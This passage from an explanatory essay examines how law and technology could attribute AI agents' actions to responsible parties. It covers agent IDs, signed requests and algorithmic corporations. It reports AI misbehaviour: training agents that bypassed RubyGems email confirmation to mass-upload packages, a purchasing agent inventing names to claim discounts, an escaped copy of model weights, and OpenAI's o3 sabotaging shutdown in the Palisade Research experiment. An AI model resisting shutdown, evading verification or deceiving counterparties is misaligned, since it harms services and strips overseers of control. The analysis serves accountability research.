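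The decisive confirmation came from OpenAI, the company under suspicion. RubyGems couldn't identify the operator even though it had the accounts and the uploaded files. The researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them. Willison thinks OpenAI either hadn't been able to find the episode in its own logs or had found it and kept quiet. The first explanation is plausible, since OpenAI was still searching its records for unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. If it is correct, even the agents' operator couldn't readily connect them with what they had done.

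### Five ways to count one order

RubyGems mostly needed what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, the link between an AI's action and a responsible human or company. They compare it to the rules that make banks check who their customers are. This link is hard to establish partly because people who run agents could be liable for an agent's mistakes, so even those who mean no harm have a reason to make their agents hard to trace. Starting another instance is also far easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a shell company.

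An agent's name often identifies the wrong party. In the household network story, an agent appears in the logs as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)". If the name is genuine, it leads to Anthropic, which makes Claude, but a user of the network-mapping service or someone else may have given the agent its task. The RubyGems case was simpler in this respect because OpenAI had both made the agents and set them to work.

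Thick identity, which separates one agent from another, depends on what we decide to count. Suppose the purchasing agent in case 5 starts four helpers for the chair order and gives each five of the 20 accounts. Three helpers run on the Californian model and one on a cheaper model from another company. The main agent crashes during the night, and the builder's software restarts it from the saved conversation.

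| What one counts | Number | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of weights | 2 | The Californian model and the cheaper one |
| Running processes | 6 | Four helpers, and the main agent before and after the crash |
| Conversations | 5 | The restarted agent continues its old conversation |
| Groups with a common task | 1 | All of them are buying the same chairs |
| Customers, as the seller sees them | 20 | One for each account |

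There is more than one correct way to count agents. Arbel and colleagues argue that if the law is to penalise agents themselves, it should count whatever shares a set of goals as one agent. Their example is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents.

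Suppose both twins are satisfied as long as either gets what she wants. Anna will confess to what Betty did, or give Betty her property before a court can seize it. Punishing one twin achieves nothing while the other is free to carry on, so the law has to treat them as one person.

Two instances of the purchasing agent could do the same. One takes the €7,600 in discounts, transfers the money to the other and shuts down. Anyone who won a judgment against the instance that placed the order would then collect nothing. But if the two instances had unrelated customers and goals, making the second pay for what the first did would be unfair and useless.

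### Six difficulties

Arbel and colleagues list six reasons why these units are hard to find in practice. Agents often work in swarms, and it may be unclear whether the copies in a swarm share one set of goals. Agents can also work with agents based on another company's model, like the helper on the cheaper model, so shared weights are neither necessary nor sufficient for a shared purpose.

Agents also change over time. A builder may replace the underlying model, rewrite the standing instructions and trim the memory until nothing of the original agent remains, which makes it unclear whether it is still the same agent. Operators start other agents for a job of a few minutes and then delete them. In the household story, some of the agents had been gone for months when the FBI came.

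Copying also makes it unclear which agent is responsible for earlier actions. If an operator copies an agent's weights, instructions and conversation, the two resulting agents have an equal claim to be the original. If one gets the full conversation and the other only half, it is even harder to decide which should answer for an earlier promise.

The last of the six difficulties is that an agent's goals are hard to observe. Nobody can read them off its weights, and behaviour can mislead, because two agents may act alike while pursuing different goals. This is probably the most serious of the six for a court. Lawmakers can settle some of the others by convention, much as they have decided that a company survives the replacement of its entire staff. But even with a convention, a judge cannot determine whether two agents share a goal without good evidence of each one's goals.

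Arbel and colleagues cite one experiment that bears on how models treat their own copies. Palisade Research, a non-profit, tested whether models would interfere with a program that was about to shut them down. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 sabotaged the program in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when instructed to let "the machine" be shut down rather than "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when the researchers told them that this was their only copy and that they would never run again.

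Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. That is possible, but a prompt about never running again is also more dramatic, which alone might produce more dramatic behaviour. The experiment is a weak basis for deciding that all instances of a model are one agent.

In case 6, the answer would affect how the developer tries to prevent an escape. If a model's goals concern only the present conversation, sending its weights elsewhere wouldn't help it, because the copy would be a separate agent. But one escaped copy would be enough to pursue the model's goals if all copies share them. The legal duties depend less on the answer. Under the EU's code of practice, the developer has to report that the weights got out, whether or not the copy counts as the same agent.

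### Different units for different duties

Philosophers have proposed other answers. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers asks what a user is talking to. The chips may change mid-conversation and millions of users share the weights, so he looks for something closer to the individual conversation. Jan Kulveit's essay *The Pando Problem* (2025) is named after a grove in Utah that looks like about 47,000 separate aspens but grows from a single root system. Kulveit argues that people expect a body, a memory and a set of aims to come together because they do in humans. In a language model, the individual might be the weights, one conversation, or the character that appears across many conversations.

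Most legal duties can be applied without choosing between these views. If a flaw makes the Californian model invent names, that flaw is in the weights, so a recall or correction has to reach every copy. The German seller needs the records of particular conversations to find out what the customer asked for. To stop the agent, the builder needs a list of running processes, including any helpers that would keep running after the main agent stopped.

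Incident reports need another unit, the incident as a whole. About 1,200 agents took part in the events that led to the Hugging Face breach, and the authorities would have learned less from 1,200 separate reports than from one good one. That report should include the number of agents, since it matters to an investigator. But a company shouldn't be able to exploit this flexibility in choosing the unit, for example by splitting a serious incident into hundreds of small ones that each fall below a reporting threshold.

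California's SB 53 requires developers to assess the risk that a model evades human control. The developer owes this duty no matter which instance is involved, just as a car maker has to deal with faulty brakes no matter which car they fail in. This narrows the gap that Arbel and colleagues see in the law, which doesn't specify how to attribute an evasion spread over many instances.

When the agent itself owes the duty or bears the penalty, we need a single answer to what counts as the same agent. O'Keefe's proposal to give agents legal duties would therefore need a theory of thick identity, but ordinary claims against the developer, the builder or the customer do not need one.

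### How an agent identifier would work

The most direct solution to thin identity is to give each agent an identifier that the people it deals with can check. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes attaching an ID to an instance, such as one chat session, and giving anyone who deals with that instance access to information about it. A user could look up its safety certifications, and an investigator could find out whom to contact or who can shut it down. The company that deploys the system is well placed to issue the IDs because it knows when each instance starts.

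In case 5, such a scheme might work as follows:

1. The Singaporean builder proves its legal identity to an organisation that keeps a register of issuers, and publishes a public key.
2. When a customer starts an order, the builder's software creates an ID for that conversation. It records the builder, the model version, a spending limit, an expiry time, an address for complaints and a code that stands for the customer. The builder signs it with the matching secret key.
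3. The agent sends the ID with its order, and signs the order with a temporary key that belongs to that ID. Someone who has merely copied the ID can't use it, because they don't have the temporary key.
4. The German seller checks both signatures, the expiry time and whether the builder has withdrawn the ID.
5. If there is a dispute, the seller sends the ID to the builder, which can find the conversation and the customer in its records. The law could require a court order before the builder gives out the customer's name.

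The customer code would have been enough to prevent the loss in the chair example. If all 20 accounts had carried the same code, the seller could have refused 19 of the discounts and saved €7,600. It wouldn't have needed to know the customer's name or how many agents it was dealing with. The builder could give the same customer a different code for each seller, so that sellers couldn't combine their records to track that customer's purchases.

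If the main agent passes work to another agent, the helper needs an ID that refers back to the main agent and gives the helper no wider permissions than the main agent has. For example, a main agent with a limit of €40,000 might authorise a helper to spend €8,000. If the helper belongs to another company, that company has to add its own signature. If a reference is missing, the seller could be left with only the name of a subcontractor that doesn't know who the customer was.

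A signature also proves only who made a statement, not that the statement is true. The builder could name one model in the ID and run another, or its reseller could substitute a cheaper model without telling the builder. Somebody would have to audit issuers and remove dishonest ones from the register. A partly false ID would still be useful as long as it led to a real company that had signed the false statement.

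### Agents without an identifier

Like Weinstock's digital dog tags, agent IDs would work only if other services restricted agents without them. A shop, for example, could limit how much such agents spend or ask for a human to confirm the order. But human visitors don't have agent IDs either, so a website that wants to exclude unidentified agents has to tell them apart from people. If it does this by asking everyone for proof of identity, people lose their anonymity.

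That cost is lower for businesses that already check who their customers are, such as banks and cloud companies. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most warranted for AIs that could have a large impact, for example by making payments or contacting real people.

The RubyGems campaign is a hard test for any such scheme. According to Infobae, OpenAI had put the agents in an environment without full internet access, and they used the repository as an improvised browser. If OpenAI had attached IDs to traffic leaving by its approved routes, these agents' traffic would not have carried them. Kitts and colleagues also found that the agents had bypassed RubyGems' email confirmation to open large numbers of accounts, so they looked like ordinary new users to RubyGems.

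RubyGems could have let anyone upload a few packages but required a verified owner for anyone who wanted to upload hundreds. Few human programmers would have noticed the limit. The agents could have spread their uploads over more accounts, but with a limit of three packages per unverified account, they would have needed at least 667 accounts to upload 2,000 packages. At one new account every two minutes, registration would have taken about 22 hours, which might have given the RubyGems team time to intervene.

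### Standards and early use

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on standards for AI agents and published a concept paper on their identity and authorisation. The paper considers how to adapt tools that companies already use, such as OAuth, a protocol that lets someone give an app limited access to an account without sharing the password. It mainly concerns agents that an organisation runs on its own systems, so it suits the bank in case 2 better than the seller in case 5, who has to deal with a stranger's agent. A concept paper is only the start of a project, and companies can ignore NIST's standards unless a law or contract requires them.

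The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, is working on a method called Web Bot Auth for the open web. An agent's operator publishes a public key on its website, and the agent signs each request it sends. The site that receives the request fetches the key and checks the signature. In 2025, OpenAI began signing requests from its ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web for customers.

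With such a signature, the German seller could identify the company whose service had sent the order, but would still have to ask that company who the customer was. The signature also covers only the products for which a company has set it up. OpenAI had the technology in 2025, but the agents that reached RubyGems in 2026 came from a training run, and investigators had to work out their origin from the names, target files and methods in the packages.

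Payment companies have a stronger reason to record what the customer wanted, because they have to settle disputes about unauthorised purchases. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, uses signed "mandates" that state what an agent may buy. A mandate for 200 chairs at the lowest price would show that the customer had authorised the purchase but not the invented names. Many companies have announced support for schemes like this, but that doesn't show that many purchases use them, and a seller can't yet assume that an honest agent will have an ID.

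### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues think an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, could provide both thin and thick identity. Humans would own the A-corp and AIs would run it. Like an ordinary company, it would be a legal person that could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

The owners would have to disclose who they are, and a sale would take effect only once it was on the public record, as with land. This is stricter than the rules for many American companies, whose owners can stay anonymous. The owners could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

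Each A-corp would also have a unique digital certificate. The owner would give it to an AI manager, which could grant other AIs limited permissions, for example to sign contracts below a certain value. An act would legally count as the A-corp's own only if it carried the certificate, whatever an AI claimed on the A-corp's behalf.

If an A-corp had bought the chairs, every order would have carried the same certificate. The seller would have seen that the 20 accounts belonged to a single buyer and could have found the human owner in the register. The A-corp's money would have been available to pay the €7,600. This would have worked despite the crash in the night, without any agent needing its own identity.

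The idea is convincing as a form of thin identity, although it does roughly what a good agent ID would do. But the certificate would not help a victim whose attacker acted without one. If the agents at RubyGems had belonged to an A-corp, they could have left the certificate off. The victim would still have had to examine packages, and the A-corp could have pointed out that it had legally done nothing. Legislators would have to prevent that defence, for example by making the owner answer for uncertified acts by agents under the A-corp's control.

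### Would control of money create coherent agents?

Arbel and colleagues make a much bolder claim about thick identity. They expect A-corps to sort out which AIs share a set of goals, and don't try to work this out in advance themselves. Their reason is that an AI needs resources, above all computing power, to achieve almost anything. An AI manager that hands its certificate to an AI with different goals risks losing the A-corp's money. The manager would therefore test its subordinates, watch what they do and give wide permissions only to those it trusts.

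Some managers would get this wrong. Their A-corps would waste money, lose business and eventually be unable to pay for computing power. The A-corps that survived would be those whose managers pursue one consistent set of goals, and they would respond to fines much as companies do. Arbel and colleagues accept that subordinates might have other goals, but expect those subordinates to have less power over what the A-corp does.

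The argument has some force, because the manager would have its own interest in finding disloyal subordinates and would see far more of their work than a regulator could. But the manager would face the observation problem too, since it can't read another AI's goals from that AI's weights any more than a human can. Arbel and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models can report some of their own goals and internal processes, but an AI that wanted access to the money would have a reason to report them falsely.

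A larger problem arises if the twins are two separate A-corps. The threat of losing money gives each manager a reason to keep out AIs that don't share its goals, but no reason to bring together all the AIs that do. Anna-corp and Betty-corp might run on the same weights and have identical goals but separate certificates. Anna-corp could then break the law, transfer its money to Betty-corp and go bankrupt, and the money would still serve both managers' goals. Courts can reverse some transfers that a debtor makes to cheat its creditors, but they would first have to discover the connection. Common human ownership would be a good clue, but courts using it would be relying on thin identity.

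Deterrence also depends on how much the A-corp has to lose. Suppose an A-corp can gain €7,600 by cheating and has a 50% chance of being caught and fined €20,000. If it has €50,000, the expected penalty is €10,000, and cheating doesn't pay. If it has €3,000, the most it can lose is €3,000, so the expected penalty is only €1,500 and cheating pays. An owner could therefore weaken deterrence by spreading the same business over many A-corps with few assets. Requirements for minimum capital or insurance would help, as they do for some human businesses.

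A fine also wouldn't affect an agent with no assets to lose, unless its operator responded by changing how it trains or supervises agents. The agents at RubyGems seem to have been in this position. As far as anyone has reported, they weren't spending money of their own. OpenAI supplied the computing power for the training run, RubyGems stored the files, and RubyDoc.info's servers fetched some of the data.

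### Objections to companies run by AI

Some critics reject the premise that AIs can respond to legal incentives. Maarten Herbosch has argued that agents are still so limited, and need to consult humans so often, that there is little reason to treat them as legal persons. Arbel and colleagues reply that this "already feels dated", since agents can complete software tasks that take expert engineers nearly five hours, making many decisions that no human reviews. They add that their argument does not require an AI to be conscious. They compare agents to bacteria, which move towards food and away from poison, and say the law only needs agents to respond to incentives with similar reliability. They have also built a public simulation that shows language models changing their behaviour as legal penalties change.

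This kind of simulation shows that a model can take a penalty into account when the penalty is part of the situation it is given. It is weaker evidence that an agent would do so while working on another task. The purchasing agent was looking for cheap chairs, and it might never have considered a lawsuit unless its builder had designed it to.

Deven Desai and Mark Riedl prefer to keep responsibility with people and with the companies that deploy agents, and think existing technical and commercial systems restrain much bad behaviour. Arbel and colleagues respond that if a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, it would be perverse if the law could hold only Wal-Mart liable, because the employee knew about the plan and could easily have stopped it. The comparison works only if a penalty changes what the agent does. The threat of prison can deter a human employee in any job, but an agent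 that exists for ten minutes has no future for a penalty to affect. The A-corp is meant to solve this by giving the manager a lasting stake, so the argument again depends on how well the manager controls its subordinates.

Giving AIs their own property could also make some dangers worse. Safety researchers have long worried that an AI with almost any goal would try to acquire resources. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law can use this need for resources to influence AIs. That works while an A-corp has more to lose from a penalty than it could gain by breaking the law. But an A-corp that had behaved well for years might become rich enough to move its operations beyond a court's reach, and its good record would not guarantee that it would keep behaving well.

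Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, because they would be most useful to criminals and might register wherever the rules were weakest. A 2026 proposal in Argentina for companies run by AI has made the worry about registration more concrete. A foreign seller would need to know whether such a company had to name its human owners and keep enough money to pay for the harm it caused. If it had to do neither, the seller could identify the company by its name and registration number but would have no one to pursue.

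Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough. They propose that governments require A-corps at points agents can't easily avoid, such as access to the American market and computing power. A cloud company could then refuse to rent chips to an AI that had no certificate. This would hinder the runaway copy in case 6, which has to run on rented chips. But a thief with a legitimate company could still rent chips in that company's name, and the cloud company would see a properly identified customer.
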